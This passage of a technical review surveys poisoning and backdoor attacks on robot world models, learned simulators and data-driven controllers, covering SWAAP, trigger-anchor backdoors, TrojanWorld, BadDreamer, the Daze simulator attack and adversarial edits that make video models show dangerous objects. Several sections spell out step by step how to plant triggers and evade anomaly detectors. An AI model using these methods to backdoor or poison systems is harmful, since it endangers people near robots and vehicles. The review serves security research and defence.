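| pick-cube | 161 | 158 | 147 | 117 |
| stack-cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

Most of the poisoned agents still perform their tasks, but less well. SWAAP reduces the return by between 4% (on cheetah-run) and 25% (on dog-run). Averaged over the twelve tasks, the reduction is 13% with SWAAP, compared with 7% with a random target and 39% when the attacker replaces the model.

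The comparison with the random target is more informative. SWAAP does more damage than the random target on the five running and walking tasks and on soccer, by a margin larger than the spread between seeds. The two are level on stack-cube, and the random target does about twice as much damage on push. On the remaining four tasks, SWAAP's lead is smaller than the spread. So the search for a harmful model is worthwhile on about half the tasks.

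Even there, its contribution is hard to isolate. On push, both attacks moved the model about equally far from the true dynamics. The model's relative prediction error rose from 0.080 to 0.171 with SWAAP and to 0.176 with the random target, and any disturbance of that size seems enough to spoil the task. On dog-run, the random target hardly moved the model (0.054, compared with 0.052 for the clean model and 0.064 under SWAAP). Part of SWAAP's lead may therefore come from choosing a target that a network can readily learn, rather than one that is especially harmful. In SWAAP's favour, its damage kept growing when Hu and colleagues loosened the penalty on conspicuous forgeries, while the random target's damage levelled off.

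The gap between SWAAP and replacing the model outright shows how much the attacker loses by working through data. In one humanoid-walk test with 30% of the records altered, the poisoned model moved only about a quarter of the way from the clean model to the harmful one. SWAAP did better than replacement only on the soccer task, and that difference is within the spread. The search that produces the harmful model doesn't account for how easily fine-tuning can reach it, and Hu and colleagues call a joint search the obvious improvement.

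Forging more records did more damage. With the looser penalty, the humanoid-walk return fell from 866 to 844 when 1% of the records were altered, 739 at 5%, 521 at 10% and 242 at 30%. Adding clean data weakened the effect only slowly. When the same 500 forged records sat among 25,000 records instead of 5,000, the return was still only 679.

The attack's effect also depended on the planner's settings. With 1,024 candidate plans and three-step rollouts, the clean agent scored 875 and the poisoned one 656. With six-step rollouts, the scores were 812 and 87, as expected if the false predictions compound. Hu and colleagues describe the attack as slightly less effective at longer horizons, but in their results this was true only where the clean agent was already failing.

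### Consistent logs, other models and less knowledge

A log of consecutive steps records each intermediate state twice, as the outcome of one action and as the starting point of the next. If only one copy is altered, a simple comparison would reveal the mismatch. Hu and colleagues therefore tried a variant that alters both, beyond their original limit of changing only outcomes. With 5% of the transitions selected, the humanoid-walk return fell from 868 to 784. The data also looked slightly less natural, with an average relative residual of 0.102 instead of 0.090. In the main version, simple detectors mostly missed the forgeries, and one kind of robust training made the damage worse.

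Altering 15% of the records reduced DINO-WM's success rate at Push-T from 92% to 77%. Installing the harmful model directly reduced it to 72%.

In a gray-box test, the attacker had a world model that covered only soccer, while the victim's model covered many tasks and had a different encoder. The attacker altered raw observations instead of latent states. The victim's return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on push, a task the attacker had not prepared for. The returns varied by several hundred points from episode to episode, so this is weak evidence that such forgeries transfer.

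SWAAP corrupts the model itself. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) instead describes altered robot recordings that look safe and do harm only once someone feeds them to a world model to generate training data.

### Agents that learn while they act

Poisoning attacks that don't require knowledge of the environment's dynamics predate attacks on world models. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) attacks agents that improve a policy directly from each new batch of experience. The attacker observes the batches and can alter states, actions or rewards, but only in a limited number of batches and by a limited amount.

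Such an attacker cannot plan the whole attack in advance, because later batches do not exist yet and depend on what the agent learns from the current one. Judging a forgery by its immediate effect can also backfire. An action with a poor reward may lead to an excellent state, so luring the agent into it would help the agent. Sun and colleagues attack in the rounds when a small change would shift the policy most, and they choose the change using a critic, a learned estimate of future reward.

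SWAAP's attacker has an easier task than Sun and colleagues' attacker in some respects, because it has the complete fine-tuning set and an environment to practise in. But Sun and colleagues' forgeries act on the policy in a single update, whereas SWAAP's must still have an effect after a model has been trained on them and a planner has searched using that model.

### Poisoned data in control engineering

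Control engineers study the same problem in systems simple enough for proofs. In a linear system, the next state is x′ = Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u is the control input, the matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes the effect of the input. An engineer can estimate A and B from a recorded experiment and then design a feedback rule u = Kx, or compute K directly from the records without estimating a model. The controlled system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out, if every eigenvalue of A + BK has a magnitude below 1.

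Russo and Proutiere (2021) say their paper, *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, is the first to analyse poisoning in this setting. Their attacker faces a two-level problem like SWAAP's, but this one is manageable because the engineer's controller minimises a smooth convex function of the data. The gradient of that function is therefore zero at the solution, and differentiating this condition gives an explicit formula for how the controller shifts when a record changes.

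Russo and Proutiere also proved a limit on the shift, and this limit tightens as the experiment exercises the system more thoroughly. In their simulations, however, stronger test signals sometimes made it easier for an attack to destabilise the system. *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (Russo, Molinari and Proutiere, 2021) applied the method to temperature control in a digital replica of a Stockholm apartment, where subtle changes to the data noticeably worsened the controller.

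An attacker may not need to know anything about the system. Suppose the cart's distance from the centre line of a corridor follows x′ = x + u, so it stays put unless the steering input u moves it. Forged records make it look as if x′ = −x + u, with the cart swinging to the opposite side at every step. An engineer who believes them might choose u = x, which would centre the cart in one step if the records were true. On the real cart, this rule gives x′ = 2x, so an offset of 1 centimetre grows to 1.28 metres in seven steps.

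Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved the general case. Their forged records imitate a system with A + δI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix. Any controller that stabilises the imitation gives it eigenvalues of magnitude below 1. Under the same controller, the real system's eigenvalues differ from these by δ. If δ is at least 2 in magnitude, they all exceed 1 in magnitude and the real system is unstable. With a smaller δ, some controllers would stabilise both systems.

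The proof covers every linear feedback rule an engineer might design, which is far more than anyone has shown for neural world models. But the forgery is crude. In a simulated chemical reactor, Digge and colleagues found that a consistent forged log visibly diverged from the true one within a few steps and then grew exponentially.

Attackers who know more can be much harder to detect. Defences for classifiers often assume that training examples are independent, but each state of a dynamical system depends on the previous one. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) therefore examined least-squares estimates of such systems separately, and presented an attack that evades classical statistical tests.

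Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, went further by assuming an attacker who knows the true system, the design method and the detector. The detector measures how badly the records fit the best available linear model. The attack made a simulated vehicle suspension unstable, raising the largest eigenvalue magnitude from 0.924 to 2.674, while the anomaly score stayed at practically zero. Random noise of broadly similar size left the system stable, at 0.948, and set off the detector. However, the forged readings differed substantially from the true ones. Changes a third smaller still made the system unstable, but changes about 60% smaller did not.

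Better statistics cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose a log shows a cart moving at 1 metre per second. A working sensor would produce that log if the cart were moving at that speed, but so would a sensor reading 2 metres per second if an attacker had halved every entry. The numbers are identical, so a detector that accepts the honest log must also accept the forged one. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) uses this kind of argument to prove that no detector can certify a dataset from its contents alone if an attacker could have rewritten any sensor's log.

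Knowing how many sensors the attacker reached does not help, but other assurances might, such as a long stretch of data that nobody tampered with. The attack in this argument changes only what a sensor reports, so the argument should also hold for nonlinear systems and learned world models. However, the attacker must be able to rewrite a sensor's entire log, which SWAAP's attacker cannot do because it can alter only a tenth of the records.

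Shinohara and colleagues propose a controller that begins with only protected records. As it runs, it uses fresh measurements to reconstruct the unprotected records. This works if the protected sensors are enough to determine the system's state and the fresh measurements are free of tampering.

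## Backdoors in pretrained world models

SWAAP's attack lost most of its strength because the attacker had to work through someone else's training run. A supplier who trains a world model and publishes the checkpoint has full control of the weights until the release. After that, the supplier's backdoor has to survive while the hospital that downloads the file chooses its own tasks, trains its own controller and tests the cart, all with clean data.

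Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on a single graphics card in a few hours, so a hospital that distrusts the published file could train its own. Few organisations could do the same with a large video model. According to *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, NVIDIA used 4,096 of its H100 processors to train Cosmos-Predict2.5. NVIDIA trained the newer Cosmos 3 on 20 trillion tokens of data, including 400 million videos, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). NVIDIA's *10M Downloads and Counting* reports 10 million downloads of Cosmos models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and suggests that developers train them further for robots and vehicles.

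Riaño and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the world model before release and chooses a trigger and a target action, such as a hard left turn. The attacker cannot change the planner, the actor's code, the reward, the goal image or the victim's data, and the victim never sees the trigger during training or testing.

In the main DreamerV3 experiments, the victim leaves the downloaded encoder and dynamics unchanged. The backdoor also remained after moderate further training on clean data.

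### Why a false output is not enough

Robot policies that turn camera images directly into actions are vulnerable to backdoors much as image classifiers are, because an attacker can directly train them to produce the wrong output. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two backdoors in such a policy. The backdoored policy completed 92.6% to 98.6% of its simulated tasks without the trigger and none with it.

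The main threat to this kind of backdoor is further training, which can overwrite it. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier attack on robot policies had an average success rate of only 31.7% after users fine-tuned the model on clean simulated tasks. Their own attack kept a success rate of 95.3% because they placed the backdoor in parts of the network that fine-tuning hardly changes.

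A world model doesn't output actions, so a supplier can't corrupt them directly. Suppose the supplier trains the encoder to map every image containing a red sticker to one particular latent state. This determines where the cart's predictions start, but not what the cart does next. The supplier also has to shape the predictions around that latent state so that the hospital's own training teaches the cart to make the hard left turn.

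### Making one action look safe

For agents trained in imagination, Riaño and colleagues build the backdoor from a few false predictions:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary latent state, the anchor z\*.
2. The encoder learns to map any image with the trigger to the anchor, whatever else the image shows.
3. The dynamics learn that the target action a\* keeps the agent at the anchor, so f(z\*, a\*) ≈ z\*.
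4. The dynamics also learn that every other action leads to a distant "trap" state, and that no action leads out of it.

Training on clean data continues alongside these steps, so the model predicts normally elsewhere.

The victim's actor learns the attacker's action from these predictions. Suppose the victim's reward predictor gives 0.5 points per step at the anchor and nothing in the trap. Over 16 imagined steps, repeating the target action earns 8 points before discounting, while any other first action earns 0.5. The actor therefore learns to choose the target action at the anchor without encountering the trigger. Once deployed, the actor no longer uses the model's predictions, but it still relies on the encoder. When the red sticker appears, the encoder outputs the anchor and the actor turns hard left.

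Riaño and colleagues use a running average of latent states from clean data as the anchor. They avoid an especially good state because the actor would head there in normal use and perform the target action without a trigger. They also avoid a very unusual state because the actor would never train there, so the trigger would produce an arbitrary action.

The attacker also doesn't know what reward the victim's model will assign to the trap, so the attack relies on the victim's reward predictor giving a low reward to a latent state far from ordinary ones. This seems likely when the agent is rewarded for walking or running, but the attack doesn't guarantee it for every possible reward function.

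### Changing the ranking of plans

A planner has no actor that could learn to take a particular action at the anchor. One false transition does not determine which plan its search selects, so the attacker has to change the predicted costs of many plans together.

Riaño and colleagues keep the anchor and the predictions that make the target action stable there. They replace the trap with a training term that imitates the planner's search and penalises the model when the winning plan starts with the wrong action. The real search keeps some plans and discards the rest, so a small change in a discarded plan's cost usually has no effect on the result and provides no gradient to follow. The imitation gives every plan some weight, with more for lower-cost plans, so each cost affects the result smoothly.

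The attack can still work when the victim's planner uses different search settings from the attacker's imitation of it. Riaño and colleagues varied the number of candidate plans, the number kept and the number of rounds on Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm must reach a target. The planner's action pointed closely in the attacker's direction on 81% to 95% of the steps with the trigger. The lowest figure came from the longest search, which used 50 rounds instead of the usual 30. Longer search therefore weakened this attack slightly, but it can also make a planner more likely to exploit errors in its model.

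### Results with and without the trigger

The table shows success rates for the four planning tasks and average returns for the four tasks with a trained actor. "Match" is the cosine between the agent's action and the target action while the trigger, a red patch added to the camera image, is present. It is 1 if the actions point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column gives results for a clean model shown the same trigger.

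| Task | Unmodified model | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Match | Clean control, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 81% | 78% | 10.7% | 0.95 | 81% → 52% |
| Two rooms | 88% | 86.7% | 28.7% | 0.89 | 87% → 87% |
| Push-T | 90% | 82% | 1.3% | 0.88 | 96% → 94% |
| Cube | 72% | 66.7% | 24.7% | 0.69 | 68% → 60% |
| Walker walk | 958 | 961 | 42 | 1.00 | 940 → 940 |
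| Cheetah run | 874 | 861 | 1 | 1.00 | 887 → 875 |
| Quadruped walk | 697 | 519 | 209 | 0.95 | 591 → 585 |
| Walker run | 491 | 445 | 40 | 0.33 | 579 → 540 |

The result is clearest on Walker walk. The backdoored model performs as well as the clean model until the patch appears, and then all six joints follow the attacker's command. The patch has no effect on the clean model.

On Reacher, the patch alone lowers the clean model's success rate by 29 percentage points, so its ordinary disruptive effect could account for a good part of the backdoored model's 67-point drop. The direction of the actions is stronger evidence of a backdoor, because under the patch the backdoored model's actions match the target almost exactly, while the clean model's actions have no relation to it.

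The backdoor visibly lowers performance on Quadruped, where the agent has to coordinate 12 action dimensions. Without the trigger, the return falls from 697 to 519, about a quarter, and the trigger controls only 8 of the 12 dimensions. A user who knew what return to expect from a good model might notice the drop. But the clean control, which had some further training, reached only 591, so a lower score would not prove tampering.

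Longer rollouts can also expose the backdoor. When Riaño and colleagues trained Walker actors on 25 imagined steps instead of 15, the return without the trigger fell from 928 to 659 with the backdoored model, but only from 959 to 899 with the clean one. They attribute both declines to accumulating prediction errors, which the false dynamics make worse.

### Sabotage is easier than control

Riaño and colleagues removed parts of the attack one at a time. Without the part that imitates the planner's search, the match on Reacher fell from 0.95 to 0.14, but the success rate with the trigger was only 4%. The attacker could no longer steer the arm but could still make it fail. Similarly, without the predictions that make the target action stable, the match on Walker was only 0.26, but the actor's return with the trigger was still only 41.

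Without the trap, the attacker also lost control of the Walker, with a match of −0.04, and the return without the trigger fell to 743. The part that prevents escape from the trap mattered less. When it was removed, the actor still closely followed the target on 77% of the steps with the trigger.

The attack on the Walker became harmless only when the encoder was no longer trained to map trigger images to the anchor. The return with the trigger was then 942, because the deployed actor had no other connection to the false dynamics. But a planner still uses the dynamics after deployment, and the dynamics can respond directly to a conspicuous patch. On Reacher, the attack without this training still controlled 65% of the steps when the trigger was a patch, but only 12% when it was faint noise.

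Other triggers worked about as well as the patch, including a change in the arm's colour, a blue tint and moderate noise over the whole image. With very faint noise, the match was still 0.91, but the success rate without the trigger averaged only 45% and varied widely between training runs. The encoder could no longer reliably separate images with the trigger from clean ones, so the false behaviour also appeared in normal operation.

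### Transfer to a new task

The attacker fixes the target action when releasing the model, before the victim chooses a task. Riaño and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would still work on a different task by preparing it with Walker walk and letting the victim train the same simulated body to run. The trigger lowered the return from 445 to 40.

The attack gave only partial control of the Walker. Four of the six joints followed the target, but the other two moved almost fully in the opposite direction, so the average match was only 0.33. Riaño and colleagues suggest that the actor settled on a pose more natural for running. Partial control would still be enough to make the Walker fall, but it might not be enough to produce a precise movement.

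This is evidence for transfer between two related tasks with one body.

### A visible object as the trigger

TrojanWorld, the attack by Huang and colleagues, uses a magenta ball as its trigger. The ball is visible for about 16% of an episode. The agent cannot collide with it, so the ball changes only what the agent sees.

The attacker starts with a complete agent, freezes its actor or planner, and changes only the world model. The victim runs that same actor or planner, so the backdoor does not have to survive new training, and the attacker can measure exactly how each change to the latent state affects the action.

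The attacker trains the world model with three objectives in addition to ordinary prediction:

- **While the ball is visible,** the agent should choose the target action. With an actor, the attacker adjusts the latent state until the actor outputs that action. With a planner, the attacker raises the score of a plan that starts with the target action above its strongest competitors.
- **When no ball has appeared,** the actor should make the same choices as before, or the planner should give plans the same relative scores.
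- **After the ball disappears,** the agent should continue to prefer the target action.

Huang and colleagues tested TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, a relative of DreamerV3 that learns without reconstructing images. The table shows results averaged over two tasks from the DeepMind Control benchmark, which measures return. "Action error" is the typical distance from the target action in each action dimension, so zero means perfect control.

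| Agent | Action error with ball visible | Action error after ball disappears | Loss of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, unmodified | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.05% |
| DreamerV3, backdoored | 0.030 | 0.138 | 45% |
| R2-Dreamer, unmodified | 0.952 | 0.945 | 0.03% |
| R2-Dreamer, backdoored | 0.026 | 0.033 | 47% |
| TD-MPC2, unmodified | 0.883 | 0.880 | 1.3% |
| TD-MPC2, backdoored | 0.217 | 0.866 | 18% |

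The backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of the original return when no ball appeared. Control was less precise on the other benchmarks. DreamerV3's action error with the ball visible was 0.277 on Metaworld's robot-arm tasks and 0.322 on RoboDesk, a set of simulated desktop tasks.

TD-MPC2 was harder to attack. On Metaworld, an older method adapted to the same setting controlled TD-MPC2's actions more precisely than TrojanWorld did, with an error of 0.316 compared with 0.423. On RoboDesk, TrojanWorld's error was 0.094, but the task success rate fell by just 6%. Controlling the robot for a short time does little damage if it can recover afterwards.

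The success rates are rough because Huang and colleagues ran only ten episodes per condition. In some settings, the ball appeared to reduce even an unmodified agent's success by 20% or 25%. The action errors are better evidence, since each episode contains many actions.

### Why control can outlast the trigger

In one test on Reacher, Riaño and colleagues showed the trigger from step 100 to step 199. The average match with the target action was 0.02 before, 0.88 during and 0.06 afterwards. The arm then returned to its original goal and reached it every time. But Huang and colleagues found that on Finger Spin, a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, DreamerV3 kept moving in the target direction for the rest of the episode after the ball disappeared. Its average match over that period was 0.948.

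One reason is that DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer calculate each latent state from the previous one as well as the new image, so the ball can affect later states after it has left the scene. TD-MPC2 plans from only a few recent images, so once the ball is no longer in them, the planner has no information about the trigger.

The effect of trigger duration supports this explanation. On Finger Spin, TD-MPC2 lost 17.9% of its return when the ball was visible for 16% of the episode, and 99.8% when it was visible throughout. An attacker can therefore defeat TD-MPC2 too, but has to keep the trigger in view.

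Lasting control in these experiments required both a memory and training to exploit it. In the Walker experiment by Riaño and colleagues, DreamerV3 also returned to normal when the patch disappeared, even though it has the same kind of memory. Huang and colleagues trained their backdoor to continue after the trigger. When they removed that objective, DreamerV3's action error after the trigger on Finger Spin rose from 0.008 to 0.799, close to the unmodified agent's 0.927. They suggest, as a plausible but unproven explanation, that the agent's latent state remains in a region associated with the target action.

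The damage can also outlast the attacker's control. In one RoboDesk episode, the robot had already completed its task when the ball appeared, and the target action made it undo its work. For the hospital cart, a brief loss of control at the top of the ramp could cause lasting damage.

### Teaching a driving model that a cyclist will vanish

The attacks described so far make the agent perform an action the attacker chose. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) instead gives a driving system a false forecast and leaves the system to choose its action. The system has two parts. VaViM, a video world model, predicts the next four camera frames from the previous four. VaVAM, an action module, uses VaViM's internal representation of the scene to choose the car's path.

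The attacker alters some of the video clips used to fine-tune VaViM. In each one, the attacker adds an approaching delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the first four frames and leaves the next four, which contain no riders, as they were recorded. VaViM learns to predict that this rider will vanish and leave the road clear.

Shuai and colleagues then froze VaViM and trained VaVAM on clean driving data. VaVAM correctly learned that a car can continue along a clear road, but this became dangerous when VaViM falsely predicted a clear road.

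| Result when the yellow rider appears | Clean fine-tuning | 2.5% altered clips | 5% altered clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from all four predicted frames | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Car continues when it should slow or stop | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The altered models performed slightly better than the clean one on ordinary driving, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the attack. The poison is unlikely to have caused the improvement, which probably reflects variation between training runs.

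The false forecasts extended beyond the yellow rider. When 5% of the clips were altered, a rider in blue vanished from the predictions 34% of the time and a yellow bicycle 40% of the time. Shuai and colleagues interpret these rates, which are lower than the yellow rider's, as evidence that the backdoor is specific to its trigger. But they are still about twice the rate at which the yellow rider vanished from the clean model's predictions, so a test with many different cyclists might reveal a problem even if the tester did not know the trigger.

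BadDreamer poisons VaViM through its training data, so the attack does not require a malicious model supplier. But if the developer published the poisoned checkpoint, anyone who trained an action module on it could inherit the false forecast.

### Real cameras and larger models

None of these three teams tested a trigger in front of a real camera. Riaño and colleagues edited simulated images or changed colours inside the simulator, Huang and colleagues rendered their ball in simulation, and Shuai and colleagues edited the rider into real driving footage. Shuai's team measured only the path the car would have chosen. The car's decisions did not affect what happened next, so the team did not measure collisions.

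A real trigger would vary in position, lighting and movement. When Huang and colleagues moved the ball by 2 centimetres in one robot-arm task, the action error rose from 0.31 to between 0.36 and 0.51, depending on the direction. The task still failed more than half the time, but the attacker's control was less precise.

Zhou and colleagues, whose backdoor attack survived fine-tuning, also tested it on a real robot arm with everyday objects as triggers. The attack succeeded 79.8% of the time on average across three tabletop tasks. This makes a physical trigger for a world model plausible, although their backdoor was in a policy that outputs actions directly.

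None of the three teams tested models as large as Cosmos either. Huang and colleagues did not try substantially larger models because training and testing them would have cost too much. Availability also affects which models researchers attack. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), which attacks LeWorldModel by altering its input images, cites the model's public checkpoints and planning code as the reason for choosing it.

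## Corrupted simulators and synthetic training data

A developer can delete a simulator once training ends, but the policy keeps what it learned there. A backdoored checkpoint, by contrast, works only while its encoder remains part of the agent. If the hospital cart learned to drive in a corrupted simulator, its software would contain the resulting policy but no trace of the simulator, and the policy would drive well most of the time.

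Popular robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take an action and return the next state, while the developer calculates the rewards in separate code. Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning agents had to read and change those rewards, which a simulator's supplier often can't do. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Daze, an attack that neither reads nor changes the rewards.

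### Disconnecting actions from their effects

In almost any task, acting at random gives poor results. A simulator can therefore punish an agent without knowing what the task is, by ignoring the agent's choices and moving at random. Daze uses this punishment to teach a target action:

1. In ordinary states the simulator is accurate, but on a small share of steps it adds the trigger to the observation it returns.
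2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator executes random actions for several steps. The further the agent's action was from the target, the longer this lasts. A second signal marks the observations during this "dazed" period.

Every simulated movement still obeys the correct physics. Only the link between the agent's choice and the executed action is false.

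Suppose the trigger is a plus sign in the corridor and the target action is full speed ahead. In the simulator, a cart that brakes at the sign lurches about for several steps, breaks bottles and loses points. A cart that accelerates loses nothing, because the simulator discards the command and removes the sign. The cart learns to accelerate at the sign without ever experiencing the result, but in the real hospital the motors carry out the command.

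### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues assume that choosing at random is never part of an optimal policy. Let V(s) be the return from following a policy from state s, and Q(s, a) the return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. They call a policy "reasonable" if, in every state, V(s) exceeds the average of Q(s, a) over all actions. Only optimal policies have to be reasonable for the argument to hold.

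Their formula is stricter than this because it requires some reasonable policy to beat each unreasonable one from every starting state. That is impossible if an unreasonable policy is optimal except in a remote corner of the building, because the cart never goes there from some starting points.

The proof is short under the weaker assumption. At the trigger, the target action returns the agent to the ordinary state, which is worth V(s). Any other action leads to at least one random move, which is worth at most the average of Q(s, a), and that average is less than V(s). This proves the first theorem, that an optimal policy for the altered simulator always takes the target action at the trigger. Such a policy never enters a dazed state, so it faces the original task everywhere else. The second theorem states that the policy is also optimal for that task.

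With continuous actions, such as motor speeds, the guarantee holds only up to the simulator's tolerance for counting an action as correct. Both theorems also describe optimal policies, but real training finds approximately optimal ones, so experiments are needed to show whether an agent learns the rule from a rare trigger.

### Results in simulation

The table compares Daze with two earlier attacks that change rewards, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, on five simulated robot tasks. The trigger appeared on 1% of training steps. Each cell gives the share of triggered states in which the agent's action was close to the target, followed by the average return without the trigger.

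| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Return without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4%; 1,628 | 20.3%; 604 | 3.3%; 1,511 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1%; 2,322 | 25.6%; 985 | 7.5%; 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5%; −5.1 | 65.5%; −15.8 | 0.0%; −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3%; 227 | 65.5%; 224 | 99.8%; 159 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2%; 393 | 5.4%; 375 | 74.5%; 404 | 441 |

Daze is the only attack that controls the agent on all five tasks, but the comparison favors it. The two older attacks were built for agents that choose from a short list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous control themselves. Daze also disturbs more of the training, because it adds dazed steps to the triggered ones. On Half Cheetah, the dazed steps made up another 2% of all steps.

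Atari games give a fairer comparison because the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Across four games, Daze produced the target action in 97.6% to 99.9% of triggered states, compared with 88.2% to 98.6% for TrojDRL and 100% for SleeperNets. Daze therefore roughly matches attacks that have full access to the rewards.

Longer punishments worked better, as the explanation predicts. On Hopper, the shortest produced the target action only 25% to 40% of the time, and the longest 86% to 98%. The attack also worked with other training algorithms, which matters to a supplier who can't know which one customers will use. With TD3, an algorithm that learns from estimates of future reward, it reached at least 99.5% on the first three tasks in the table. With DQN, an older algorithm of that kind, it reached 96.5% on one Atari game but only 74% on another at the same trigger rate.

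In the first three tasks the trigger was an extra number attached to the state, which is much easier to recognise than an object in a camera image. Intersection and Waiter used images, and Rathbun and colleagues transferred the policies from both to real robots.

### From the simulator to a real TurtleBot

In Intersection, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot has to let another TurtleBot cross before driving on. The policy sees only images from a depth camera. The team trained it in a PyBullet copy of the real room, slightly varying the trigger's size and position. For the physical trigger, they cut a plus shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

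Without the foam shape, the robot waited for the other robot to pass and then crossed safely. When the shape was present, the robot began to stop, then drove forward and crashed into the other robot. In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carried a ball on a plate to a table. When the plus shape appeared, the robot spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

Rathbun and colleagues know of no earlier reinforcement learning backdoor that carried over from a simulator to physical robots. Their evidence is videos and recorded speeds from a few runs, which show that the transfer can happen but not how often. The simulated room was also nearly identical to the real one.

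Random movements in a simulator's logs would not reveal the attack, because developers often add random disturbances to simulated images and motor commands so that the policy can cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues therefore recommend simulators whose code the user can read, though they don't consider this infallible. Reading code is less useful for a learned simulator, because its dynamics are in its weights.

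### Where companies use learned simulators

comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software for ordinary cars. The company's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe its driving policy as the first robotics agent that reached real users after training entirely in a learned simulation. The simulator is a world model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 million minutes of video from the company's fleet. A much smaller policy then practises in the scenes it generates. The policy learns to copy actions that the same world model suggests, so a fault in the model could corrupt both the scene and the lesson.

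comma.ai had trouble with simulator flaws even without an attacker. With hand-coded simulators, its policies learned to "cheat" by exploiting visual artefacts. The company expects this to stop as long as the policy is smaller than the simulator. That may be right about accidental flaws, but a rule as simple as Daze's takes little capacity to learn, so the size of the simulator is poor protection against a deliberate one.

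Waymo (2026) builds its learned simulator on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. The simulator generates camera images and laser-scanner data for events too rare to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo uses these scenes to prepare and test its driving system. The simulator can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulated drive, so material from outside the company could shape what the driving system encounters.

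NVIDIA researchers have tested a driving model inside OmniDreams, a world that Cosmos generates as the car moves, according to NVIDIA's research page. The company also built its latest robot model, GR00T 2, on Cosmos. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing and that Siemens is evaluating it for industrial tasks. Developers can train such models further in Isaac Lab 3.0, an open-source framework based on conventional physics engines. It runs thousands of simulated robots in parallel, too many for most people to watch for odd behaviour.

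Other companies supply the simulated worlds themselves. World Labs announced in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that SceniX, which turns real rooms and objects into simulations for training and testing robots, had joined the company.

### Safe videos that become dangerous demonstrations

A learned video model can also produce recordings for a robot to imitate. NVIDIA's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* describes such a pipeline, called GR00T-Dreams. A developer first trains Cosmos-Predict2 on a limited set of human demonstrations. The model then uses one image and a written instruction to generate videos of the robot doing new tasks. A second model filters the videos, and a third, an inverse dynamics model, estimates which actions would produce the movements in them. The robot's policy then trains on the videos and actions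 together.

Rathbun and a partly different team attacked this kind of pipeline in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*. Their attacker sells recordings of a person remotely controlling a robot safely, and a policy trained directly on them would be safe. The attacker can change only the colours of the video frames, within a limit, but knows the weights of the customer's world model, which is likely to be a public checkpoint.

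A text-guided video model starts from noise and adjusts it step by step, based on the starting frames and the instruction. The attacker alters the starting frames until the adjustments for a safe instruction resemble those for a dangerous one. The customer then asks for a video of the robot putting a toy train in a gift box and gets a video of it putting in a bomb.

The team tested this on the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict2.5, after training it further on simulated household tasks. For each of nine dangerous objects, they generated 20 videos per condition and judged them by eye. A vague instruction named the safe object ("the toy train"), and a specific one also described it ("the blue and red toy train"). The camera was either in the position used in the training data or slightly away from it.

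| Dangerous result | New camera position, vague | New camera position, specific | Familiar position, vague | Familiar position, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in gift box | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Dynamite in gift box | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Gun in gift box | 100% | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Oil on stove | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cardboard on stove | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cereal box on stove | 90% | 65% | 5% | 0% |
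| Fork in microwave | 25% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Knife in microwave | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Grater in microwave | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Average | 42% | 26% | 15% | 4% |

Without an attack, the gun was the only object that ended up in the wrong place, and this happened in 5% to 10% of videos. The model was easier to mislead when the view was unfamiliar or the instruction was vague, because it had to guess more. A careful customer can write specific instructions, but the supplier chooses the camera position.

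In many of the successful attacks, the dangerous object turned into the requested one. In one video, a cheese grater became a steak just before the robot arm picked it up. The model still followed the instruction but applied it to the wrong object. A policy trained on that video would learn to reach for the grater when someone asks for steak.

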